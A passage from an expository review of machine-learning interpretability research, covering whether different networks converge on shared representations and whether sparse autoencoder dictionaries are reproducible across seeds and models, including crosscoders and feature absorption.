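$$2\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-\mu_i),$$

and its solution is unique up to rotation if μ_k is strictly greater than μ_{k+1}. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. There is a gap after 0.6 but none between the last two.

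If the pairs for photographs and captions relate somewhat different states, the encoders can disagree. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the disagreement is at most proportional to the difference between the two matrices, divided by the gap. The encoders should therefore agree best on the properties at the top of the list, which have large gaps below them. In one of their experiments, the correlation between an image encoder and a text encoder fell from 0.70 along the text encoder's first principal direction to about 0.1 by the 60th. They note that noise in the weaker directions would produce the same trend.

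### Good views and bad views

Real observations contain more than the state they depict, such as the lighting in a photograph or the wording of a caption. Neither can be inferred from the other kind of data, so no rotation can match them. Balestriero and LeCun call these details *nuisance*. A *good view* pairs two separate observations, such as two people's captions of the same photograph. A *bad view* pairs two altered copies of one observation, such as two copies of a caption with different words hidden in each.

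Hiding words in a caption leaves much of its wording intact, so training on these altered copies encourages an encoder to store that wording. Suppose an encoder has ten units, and two altered copies of a caption have a correlation of 0.7 on the scene's tenth-best-preserved property but 0.9 on the writer's style. The encoder will then use at least one of its ten units for style, and that unit is useless for matching captions to photographs.

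Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-word prediction also resembles a bad view, because the text so far and the word that follows come from the same document. They offer this as a prediction to test, since their theorem on nuisance doesn't strictly cover language models. They show that, even at its optimum, next-word prediction determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map, a weaker guarantee than one up to rotation. Vafidis and colleagues cite a similar 2021 result by Roeder and colleagues. These theorems therefore don't explain why rotations worked as well as more flexible maps when researchers swapped states between language models.

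To test the prediction, Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders of the same size on photograph captions and compared them with the image model DINOv2. Each photograph had five captions, so they could estimate how much of an encoder's output depended on the photograph rather than the wording. If the scene explains a fraction ρ of k whitened units, the squared error after the best rotation is at least 2k(1 − ρ). The table uses k = 32, for which the largest possible error is 64.

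| Training | Fraction explained by the scene | Lowest possible error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good views | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| Bad views | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Next-word prediction | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

The order is as predicted, but even the encoder trained on good views has nearly three times its lowest possible error, so wording explains only part of the disagreement. DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views.

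### Forty-two times fewer samples

Balestriero and LeCun worked at a larger scale, using the text that accompanies web images, and repeated Huh and colleagues' test with 1,024 pictures and captions. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on good views, reached a neighbour overlap of 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million samples. The same design trained on next-word prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million samples, about 42 times as many.

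That ratio is only approximate. A good-view sample contains three texts, so training with good views used only 14 times less text. The researchers also scored the next-word model only at the end of its training, and it might have reached 0.109 much earlier. The comparison at equal numbers of samples is more reliable. With a smaller encoder and 21.6 million samples, good views gave 0.108 and next-word prediction gave 0.071.

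After 900 million samples, the good-view encoder reached an average of 0.184 over three training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, reached only 0.121, and including it lowers the average to 0.168. The best language model tested, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154.

The small encoder learned indirectly from images, because an image captioner that uses CLIP wrote two of the three texts for each picture. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with a paraphrase written from the original text alone, and the overlap fell from 0.107 to 0.060. This weakens the comparison with Qwen, which had no such captions. It doesn't affect the comparison between types of training, because all of those encoders learned from the same texts. Choosing better pairs therefore increases agreement, at least on the broad groupings that ten neighbours out of 1,024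 can measure.

### When the best solution is not unique

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the pairs Balestriero and LeCun recommend make the theorem's main assumption false, because two observations of one scene show the same state. With such pairs in the four-state example, every whitened encoding has a loss of 0, whether it separates dogs from cars or the beach and the street from the park and the garage. Two encoders could therefore both be optimal and have a correlation of 0 with each other.

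Li counts how much freedom this leaves with 60 states and 8 units. An encoder assigns 8 numbers to each state, and each unit must average zero across the states, so the numbers can vary in 8 × 59 = 472 independent ways. Whitening imposes 36 conditions, which leaves 436 dimensions of equally good solutions. Rotations in 8 dimensions account for only 28 of these, so the optimal encoder is far from unique up to rotation. Two optimal encoders can differ as much as any two whitened encoders can.

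This doesn't refute the theorem, which also allows pairs that relate different states, but it means the theorem can't explain the text experiments, in which the pairs were descriptions of the same picture. Those experiments also break another assumption, because a description like "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs and so doesn't identify a state. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

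Vague captions might help, because a caption that fits several photographs links them. Li shows that the best solution can then become unique up to rotation again. But photographs and captions are vague in different ways, so the unique solution for one need not match the unique solution for the other.

In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) finds a different problem, in the term that forces the lists to spread out. The uniqueness theorem covers whitening, but the experiments used a term that pushes the encoder's outputs towards a bell curve. Xu's smallest example has two scenes with two observations each, and an encoder with one unit. An encoder that ignores nuisance can output only two values, which fit a bell curve badly, and its total loss is at least 0.418. Giving the observations of one scene the values 0.1 and 1.3, and those of the other −0.1 and −1.3, lowers the loss below 0.369.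 Every optimal encoder therefore distinguishes the two observations of at least one scene. Swapping their values gives another optimal encoder that isn't a rotation of the first. Unlike Li's case, this example has a clear gap between the eigenvalues, so a gap alone doesn't guarantee uniqueness.

In Xu's larger example, with 513 scenes, 512 whitened units and the same kind of bell-curve term, an encoder that stores only nuisance has a loss of 1.27, while any encoder that stores only the scene has a loss of 2.18. The example is more a warning about the proof than evidence about trained networks, because Xu can guarantee only that optimal encoders devote more than 0.015% of their variance to nuisance, and two of the scenes together make up half the data.

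Which details count as nuisance also depends on the purpose. Xu built a task in which the next word depends partly on the scene and more strongly on a detail that the scene doesn't determine. One encoder matched the scene closely, but a simple readout from it predicted the word with a loss of 0.674, hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. An encoder trained on next-word prediction reached 0.387. An encoder can therefore agree better with other kinds of data because it has discarded information needed to predict the next word. This fits the finding that features unique to one image model can matter as much to that model as the features it shares with others.

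Li finds that the bound 2k(1 − ρ) is the only one of Balestriero and LeCun's main theorems that still holds when pairs show the same state. The bound can be used to prove that two encoders disagree, but not that they agree. When the scene explains everything, the bound is 0, and the encoders may still have nothing in common. The experimental ranking of good views, bad views and next-word prediction also holds. The proofs do not explain why real encoders agree as much as they do when so many other solutions would be equally good. Training must somehow favour similar solutions. A preference for simple functions could have this effect, but these theorems do not cover it.

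### Shared architecture and shared data

Networks might also have similar representations because people build them in similar ways. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from eight families and to untrained versions with random weights. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design, and that training makes the models' representations less similar.

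The CKA scores alone don't establish this, because each layer of these models has more units than there are inputs (800), which inflates CKA. Neighbour overlap is a better guide, and it is also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), where chance would give about 0.006. An untrained transformer still combines the words of a problem, so problems with similar wording probably end up close together in any such model.

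But trained models may resemble each other in a different way from untrained ones. Training could replace similarity based on wording with similarity based on meaning, and total similarity could fall even as models came to share more of what they had learned. In image models, the untrained networks agreed with each other slightly more than the trained ones did, but hardly agreed with the trained ones at all. Comparing an image model with a text model removes the shared input. When Balestriero and LeCun compared a trained image encoder with an untrained text encoder, the neighbour overlap was 0.010, exactly the chance level. It rose to 0.062 after training on good views, so architecture alone can't produce this agreement.

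Shared data can make networks' representations similar. Usama and Chang cite 2025 work by Zeyu Li and others that identified overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similarity. Captions and photographs also record the same things, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences matter too. Many researchers try to build systems that resemble human thinking, and all of them favour designs that run well on existing hardware.

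Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a way to combine these explanations. They write a model's representation of an object X as

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta,$$

where Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the object has. This list is the same for all models. M(X) is the strength a particular model gives each attribute, A holds that model's direction for each attribute, and η is error from having too little data. (The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries.)

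This would explain why models agree better on neighbours than on distances. Suppose a dog and a wolf share three attributes (animal, furry, four-legged), while a dog and a chair share only "four-legged". If one model gives every attribute a strength of 0.5, the similarities to the dog are 0.75 for the wolf and 0.25 for the chair. If another model gives the attributes strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the similarities are 0.98 and 0.09. The wolf is closer to the dog in both models, but the distances differ.

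The account also predicts that models agree more on things they have seen often. Bangachev and colleagues tested this with common English words and found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on the more frequent ones. Disagreement shrank roughly with the square root of frequency, as statistical error usually does. Subtracting each model's average representation and scaling the results to equal length also increased agreement, which suggests that some differences between models are easy to remove. These findings don't prove that all models share one list of attributes, because the equation assumes it. But they fit the idea that common features come from the data, while differences come from each model's design and gaps in what it has seen.

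### Does agreement with each other mean agreement with the world?

Usama and Chang found that 14 models agreed more on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most of them solved, which is the opposite of what we should expect if networks converge on the true structure of the world. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they say they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. The differences are modest, and hard problems may be worded more alike than easy ones. Even so, agreement between models is not a reliable sign that they are right.

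*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity between networks can't establish what they represent. It draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and occurs by mistake when the person sees the horse. But the state correlates equally well with "dog, or horse in poor light", and on that reading there is no mistake. Correlation can't decide between the two readings, and comparing a second network doesn't help, because it may respond to the same horses in the same light.

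Two networks could agree completely and still be wrong about the world. In the earlier example of dogs and leashes, suppose most dogs run free, but people mainly photograph and write about dogs on leashes. A network trained on the pictures and one trained on the captions would both place "dog" close to "leash", as the proof predicts, because both learn from what people record, which misrepresents how most dogs live.

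Landau and Keren also cite the finding that wide networks can look similar by chance, and suggest that it is a practical example of the disjunction problem. But the two problems are separate, because even with a perfectly calibrated similarity score, we could not tell whether a state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light".

One influential response in philosophy is that a state's meaning depends on its function. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which a state can acquire meaning through learning if it reliably helps a system succeed and later parts of the system use it for that purpose. Older versions tied function to evolution, which would rule out neural networks. On this view, interpretability researchers who label a state "dog" need evidence about what later layers do with it, as well as which inputs produce it.

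The experiment that swapped France for Germany provides some evidence of this kind, because the receiving model used the transplanted state to look up a capital. This supports the interpretation that the state identifies France, at least for this purpose, in a way that no similarity score could. To settle harder cases, researchers would need to test inputs that fit one possible meaning of the state but not another, such as a clearly lit horse or a dog without a leash, and check both whether the state occurs and whether the model then treats the animal as a dog.

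## Do two feature dictionaries of one model agree?

Before researchers can test whether a state means "dog", they have to find the state. In language models, they often do this with a sparse autoencoder and treat its dictionary as a list of the model's features. But two dictionaries of one model can share less than half of their latents. If the list reflects the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should produce the same list. Agreement should also be easier to find here than between two networks, because both dictionaries come from the same network.

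### Same model, same text, different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

The latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm. Each latent has an *encoder* direction (a row of U in the formula from the first section), which determines which activations switch it on, and a *decoder* direction (a column of D), which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using cosine similarity as the score. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were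 at least 0.7.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a lenient threshold for treating two directions as the same, but two dictionaries are very unlikely to reach it by chance. The model's layers have 768 units, and in that many dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. In the real dictionaries, the cosines formed one group of close matches and one of poor matches, so a cut-off between them is reasonable.

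The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents by this rule. For a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per dictionary, the figure was 30%. The larger dictionary may explain the drop as much as the larger model does, since adding latents also lowered the overlap in Pythia. Longer training raised the overlap.

Training more autoencoders doesn't quickly produce a complete list of features. When Paulo and Belrose used nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell more slowly with each added seed, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

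Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose used a language model to write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation predicted which texts would activate it. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Anyone who had trained only the second autoencoder would not have found the citation latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

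They also warn that a shared seed can hide disagreement between dictionaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers find matching latents in neighbouring layers.

### Plausible explanations from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good explanation shows that a latent is a real feature of the model, whether or not the latent recurs. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the latents could not reflect anything the models had learned.

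To score an explanation, they gave it to a language model with texts in which some words were marked, and asked whether those were the words that activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger Pythia models, explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

This is possible because a random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations. An autoencoder can find a latent for the word "dog" in those patterns, and the explanation "responds to the word dog" is easy to write and check. When Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random input vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

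Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things. In random networks, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The explanation scores didn't reflect this difference because a simple latent can have a perfectly accurate explanation.

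Checking whether latents recur across seeds is another way to tell a trained network from a random one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with different seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Many latents of the trained model recurred. Few latents of the random model did, although explanations of its latents could still score highly.

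### One plane, two sets of arrows

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a latent *stable* if it recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and *unstable* if it recurred in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable.

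On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries, so two of these dictionaries share far more than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. The looser rule, which ignores encoder directions, may explain part of the difference, but the models, layers and dictionary sizes also differed. In other settings, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% in a Pythia-160M layer with a dictionary four times as large. Longer training lowered this share at first, but in the main setting it levelled off at about 8%.

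Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching off random sets of them and comparing the effect with that of switching off stable ones. Unstable latents were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so they switched off four times as many. Removing the stable latents still did much more harm to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's next-word predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations.

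Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Typical explanations of unstable latents were "the substring 'wr' at the start of words" and words containing "cran". Stable latents responded to phrases such as "no longer", or to words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. In 88% of cases, GPT-5 could tell from the explanation alone whether a latent was stable.

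The unstable latents seem minor and mostly about spelling. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that they are not random, because different dictionaries place them in the same region of the activation space. A drawing shows how a region can recur even when none of its latents do.

Suppose that part of a model's activity can be plotted as a point on a clock face, and that the points are spread evenly in all directions from the centre. Dictionary A represents this activity with three latents, drawn as arrows from the centre towards 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Dictionary B also has three, but they point towards 2, 6 and 10 o'clock. Since a latent's activation can't be negative, each dictionary needs at least three arrows to reach every point.

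Both dictionaries can reach a point one unit from the centre, towards 1 o'clock. Dictionary A uses 1.15 of its 12 o'clock arrow plus 0.58 of its 4 o'clock arrow, while dictionary B uses 1.15 of its 2 o'clock arrow plus 0.58 of its 10 o'clock arrow. For a point towards 12 o'clock, A needs one arrow and B needs two, and the reverse is true towards 2 o'clock. Over all points, the two dictionaries are equally accurate and equally sparse, so training favours neither, and which one it produces depends on the random starting weights.

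Every arrow in A is at least 60 degrees from every arrow in B, so no cosine is above 0.5. By the matching rule, the dictionaries share nothing, although both describe the same sheet of paper perfectly. A pencil standing upright on the sheet can represent a feature that varies independently of everything on the paper. Both dictionaries will have a latent that points along the pencil, because tilting that latent would make the reconstruction worse or require extra latents.

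Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial activations with 32 units. They built the activations from 100 known features, of which 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds almost always found the first 80. Latents for the 20 in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the other runs and matched the true features poorly, even though the runs broadly agreed on the plane itself. An unstable latent can therefore be a blend of real features that the autoencoder failed to separate.

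In GPT-2, the region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively span about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Two regions that large would overlap a great deal by chance, since a random 450-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues found clearer evidence by training a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents in one dictionary from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on other dictionaries. Its F1 score was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable. The unstable latents therefore lie in a similar region each time, but the researchers don't claim that all of them arise as in the drawing.

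Someone interpreting the model can't use the label "12 o'clock" in dictionary B, because no feature there points in that direction. They could still use a description of the whole sheet, such as "how the word begins".

### Making dictionaries repeatable

Part of the instability comes from how the autoencoder limits the number of active latents. The version in the first section adds a penalty on total activity. Both studies of seeds mainly used the more recent *TopK* design, which keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2:

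| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK that must also work with fewer latents | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Learned threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The older design is far more repeatable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. Researchers have tried three ways to improve repeatability without reducing accuracy.

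One is to anchor the latents to data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so that it can't point somewhere the model never goes. With millions of activations this would be too slow, so they first summarise the data as 32,000 cluster centres and average those. They also allow each direction to deviate slightly:

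$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of D are the decoder directions, C holds the cluster centres, each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is the small deviation.

On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched latents from different runs rose from 0.54 with TopK to 0.93, while the variance explained barely changed (89.5% and 89.3%). The dictionaries also did better on a test with known answers, where each picture was a collage of four objects, such as gems. The best latent for each object detected it with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

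Anchoring may not account for all of the gain in stability. On the clock face, where the activity points in every direction, it would not rule out any of the arrows. Some of the gain could come from how the latents are initialised. In Fel and colleagues' published code, each latent starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres also start from the same dictionary, much like the autoencoders in Gemma Scope. The method has so far worked mainly on images. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and could not get competitive reconstructions.

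Their own remedy is to pool the latents from many runs, remove near-duplicates, and keep the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief extra training on about 2 million tokens, the pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. Its average explanation score was 0.85, compared with 0.82, although it did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing chosen latents has the intended effect. A dictionary built from the latents that recurred least often did worse than one trained from scratch on the same 2 million tokens. The drawback of pooling is that it requires training several autoencoders to get one dictionary.

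The easiest remedy is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. Among the latents still in use after training, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, by almost the same strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used. Adding a latent's direction to the model's activations also pushed the output towards the expected concept in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3% without the penalty.

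Both gains are smaller than they look, because the penalty disabled about 90% of the latents. At one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 remained in use, so the number of shared latents rose less than the percentages suggest, from at most about 330 to about 600. The steering test also left out 115 of the 300 sampled latents because they had no valid explanation. If we count those as failures, the success rate is 8%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mainly by finding a suitable dictionary size, which they could test by training a small dictionary without the penalty.

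### Comparing dictionaries of different models

Seed dependence complicates any comparison between models. If the dictionaries of two models share 30% of their latents, the models may have different features, or the autoencoders may have divided up the same features differently.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares how the latents are arranged as well as whether individual latents match. It pairs latents from two language models by how strongly their activations correlate on the same text, then removes duplicates and pairs that respond to punctuation or have no top words in common. This typically leaves about 20% of the pairs. The paper then compares the decoder directions of the remaining latents using SVCCA, which measures similarity by finding linear combinations in the two models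 that correlate as strongly as possible.

For middle layers of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. A measure based on the distances between latents gave only 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairings. The two sets of latents are clearly related by a linear map, but their distances agree only weakly. Image and text models similarly agree better on neighbours than on distances. The result applies only to the minority of latents that passed the filters.

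A dictionary shared by several models removes the need to match features between dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* trains one for three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained to classify ImageNet. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's activations determine which latents are active for all three. Of the 6,144 latents, more than 1,000 were active about equally often in every model. A few were active almost only in DINOv2, including some for lines that converge in the distance and some for tilted scenes.

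Only 23–38% of the latents in the jointly trained dictionary had a counterpart in a dictionary trained on one of the models alone, even with a lenient cosine threshold of 0.5. The researchers take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. The low overlap could also come from ordinary seed dependence, since two dictionaries trained separately on the same model would not match fully either.

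They also report that latents active in all three models at once more often contribute more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 across all latents and 0.89 among those most often jointly active. This seems to contradict the finding from 162 vision models that shared dimensions matter no more than unshared ones. But a latent that is active often tends to have both many joint activations and a high average contribution, so the correlation may partly reflect how often each latent is active.

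Anthropic's interpretability team proposed a similar tool, the *crosscoder*, for following features across the layers of one model and for comparing different models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, presented it as preliminary work. To compare two models, a crosscoder combines their activations to decide which latents are active, and gives each latent a separate decoder direction for each model. The lengths of the two directions, d_A and d_B, indicate which model the latent belongs to:

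$$R = \frac{\|d_A\|}{\|d_A\| + \|d_B\|}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both models, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They point out that the training objective favours shared latents. A latent for "dog" lowers the reconstruction error in both models, but a latent for something only one model represents lowers it only in that model, so a dictionary with a limited number of latents learns "dog" first. In their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) likewise concludes that crosscoders trained with the standard objective overestimate how much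 two models share when the models' activations differ a lot.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution was to reserve 5% of the latents for each model alone. They found one among Qwen's that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one among Llama's for American exceptionalism. Strengthening these latents changed the models' answers accordingly. In tests with artificial data, reserving latents recovered more of the truly exclusive features, but it usually also marked more shared features as exclusive. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) likewise notes that many of the reserved latents correspond to concepts both models have. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model also tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes such errors hard to spot.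 Crosscoders can therefore suggest differences to check, but the share of latents they assign to both models is a poor measure of how much the models have in common.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that one dictionary can serve several language models. It trained a single dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In half of the training steps, all four models jointly determined which latents were active, and in the other half only one model did. Each model's latent activations also had to reconstruct the other three models' activations.

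When applied to each model separately, the finished dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as dictionaries trained for each model alone. The activations of a typical latent had a correlation of 0.785 between models, 1.8 times as high as for separately trained dictionaries matched afterwards. Training explicitly rewarded this kind of agreement, so the results show that a common description of the four models exists, but not that it is the only good one. Three runs with different seeds explained almost exactly the same amount of variance, but this doesn't show that they found the same latents, since dictionaries A and B on the clock face would also explain the same amount.

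Ognev and colleagues also extended the dictionary to a model that had no part in creating it, Hunyuan-1.8B from another company. They froze the list of latents and trained only a new encoder and decoder. This reconstructed Hunyuan's activations slightly better than a dictionary made for Hunyuan alone. For six latents with clear meanings, Hunyuan's activations also rose and fell with those of the original models, so a researcher could reuse the labels for those latents.

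Still, only about 11% of the automatic labels met a strict standard of clarity, slightly more than in the separate dictionaries (4–10%). Labels that met it in at least one model remained fairly clear in the others, with an average score of 0.85 out of 1. Scores for how strongly each latent influences the output were less consistent, with an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. A label can therefore be correct in two models that use the latent differently. Latents and concepts also don't match one to one, since the word "United" alone has two latents.

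## When one concept contains another: splitting and absorption

Every penguin is a bird, and every bird is an animal. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a flat list, so "penguin", "bird" and "animal" are three separate entries, and training favours using as few entries as possible for each input. Since "penguin" already implies the other two, the dictionary that uses the fewest entries per input can have a "bird" latent that doesn't activate on penguins, even if the network itself represents penguins as birds.

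### A bird latent with a hole in it

Suppose a network represents penguins as b + p and all other birds as b, where b and p are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Of 100 photographs of birds, 10 show penguins. An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct all 100 perfectly in two ways:

| Photographs | Representation | Active if the latents are separate | Active if the penguin latent includes b |
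|---|---|---|---|
| 90 other birds | b | bird | bird |
| 10 penguins | b + p | bird and penguin | penguin |
| Average number active | | 1.10 | 1.00 |

With separate latents, the penguin latent adds only the penguin-specific direction p, so the bird latent must add the bird direction b. A merged penguin latent adds b + p by itself, so the bird latent must stay inactive on penguins, or b would be counted twice. Both dictionaries reconstruct equally well, but the merged one represents a penguin with one active latent instead of two, so training for sparsity favors it.

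The bird latent can stay inactive on penguins if its encoder direction is b − p. Other birds are represented by b, so their dot product with this direction is 1. Penguins are represented by b + p, so their dot product is (b − p) · (b + p) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem *feature absorption* and proved that training can slide into it gradually. Let δ measure how far the two latents have merged, from 0 to 1. The bird latent's encoder direction is b − δp, and the penguin latent's decoder direction is p + δb. On a penguin, the bird latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the penguin latent has an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is

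$$(1-\delta)\,b + (p + \delta b) = b + p.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average total activation is 0.9 + 0.1(2 − δ) = 1.10 − 0.10δ. Each small step towards merging therefore lowers the penalty.

Many autoencoders keep all decoder directions at length 1, which weakens the incentive to merge but doesn't remove it. The merged latent then needs an activation of √2 on a penguin, and the average total activation is 1.04 instead of 1.00. TopK autoencoders have no penalty on activity, but merging still frees one of their k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a TopK variant too.

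In an experiment with four invented features and four latents, the autoencoder recovered every feature when the features occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the autoencoder absorbed the broader one, so the broader feature's latent stopped firing when the narrower feature was present. If the broader feature's strength varied, its latent often still fired weakly in those cases, for example at 0.22 instead of 1.

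*Feature splitting* is a related problem in which the broad latent disappears. A larger dictionary might replace "bird" with "songbird", "penguin" and "bird of prey". Splitting can be harmless, because anyone reading the dictionary can find the pieces and recombine them. Absorption is harder to notice. In the example, the photographs that most strongly activate the latent are all of birds, so a researcher would label it "bird" and have no reason to check whether it misses penguins.

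Comparing two dictionaries of the same model may not reveal the hole either. Suppose one dictionary has separate latents and the other has the merged version. The two bird latents have a cosine of 1 between their decoder directions and 0.71 between their encoder directions. For the two penguin latents, the decoder cosine is 0.71 and the encoder cosine is 1. All four values exceed the 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used, so both latents would count as shared, even though only the first dictionary's bird latent fires on penguins.

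### Words that start with S

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of a word, because they could check this concept in every case. They prompted Gemma-2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe to identify that letter from the activations at the new word, then compared the probe with the latents in Gemma Scope's autoencoders. The best latents did not do as well as the probe in any of the autoencoders.

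One latent in the fourth layer seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the S latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly. It therefore contributed about as much of the S direction as the S latent did for other words.

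Switching off the "short" latent changed the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers removed the S direction from this latent before switching it off, the effect nearly disappeared. So the model did use the information that "short" starts with S, and the gap was in the dictionary, not the model.

To count such cases automatically, they used this procedure:

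1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one, and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, which is a sign of splitting.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much switching off each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
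4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's.

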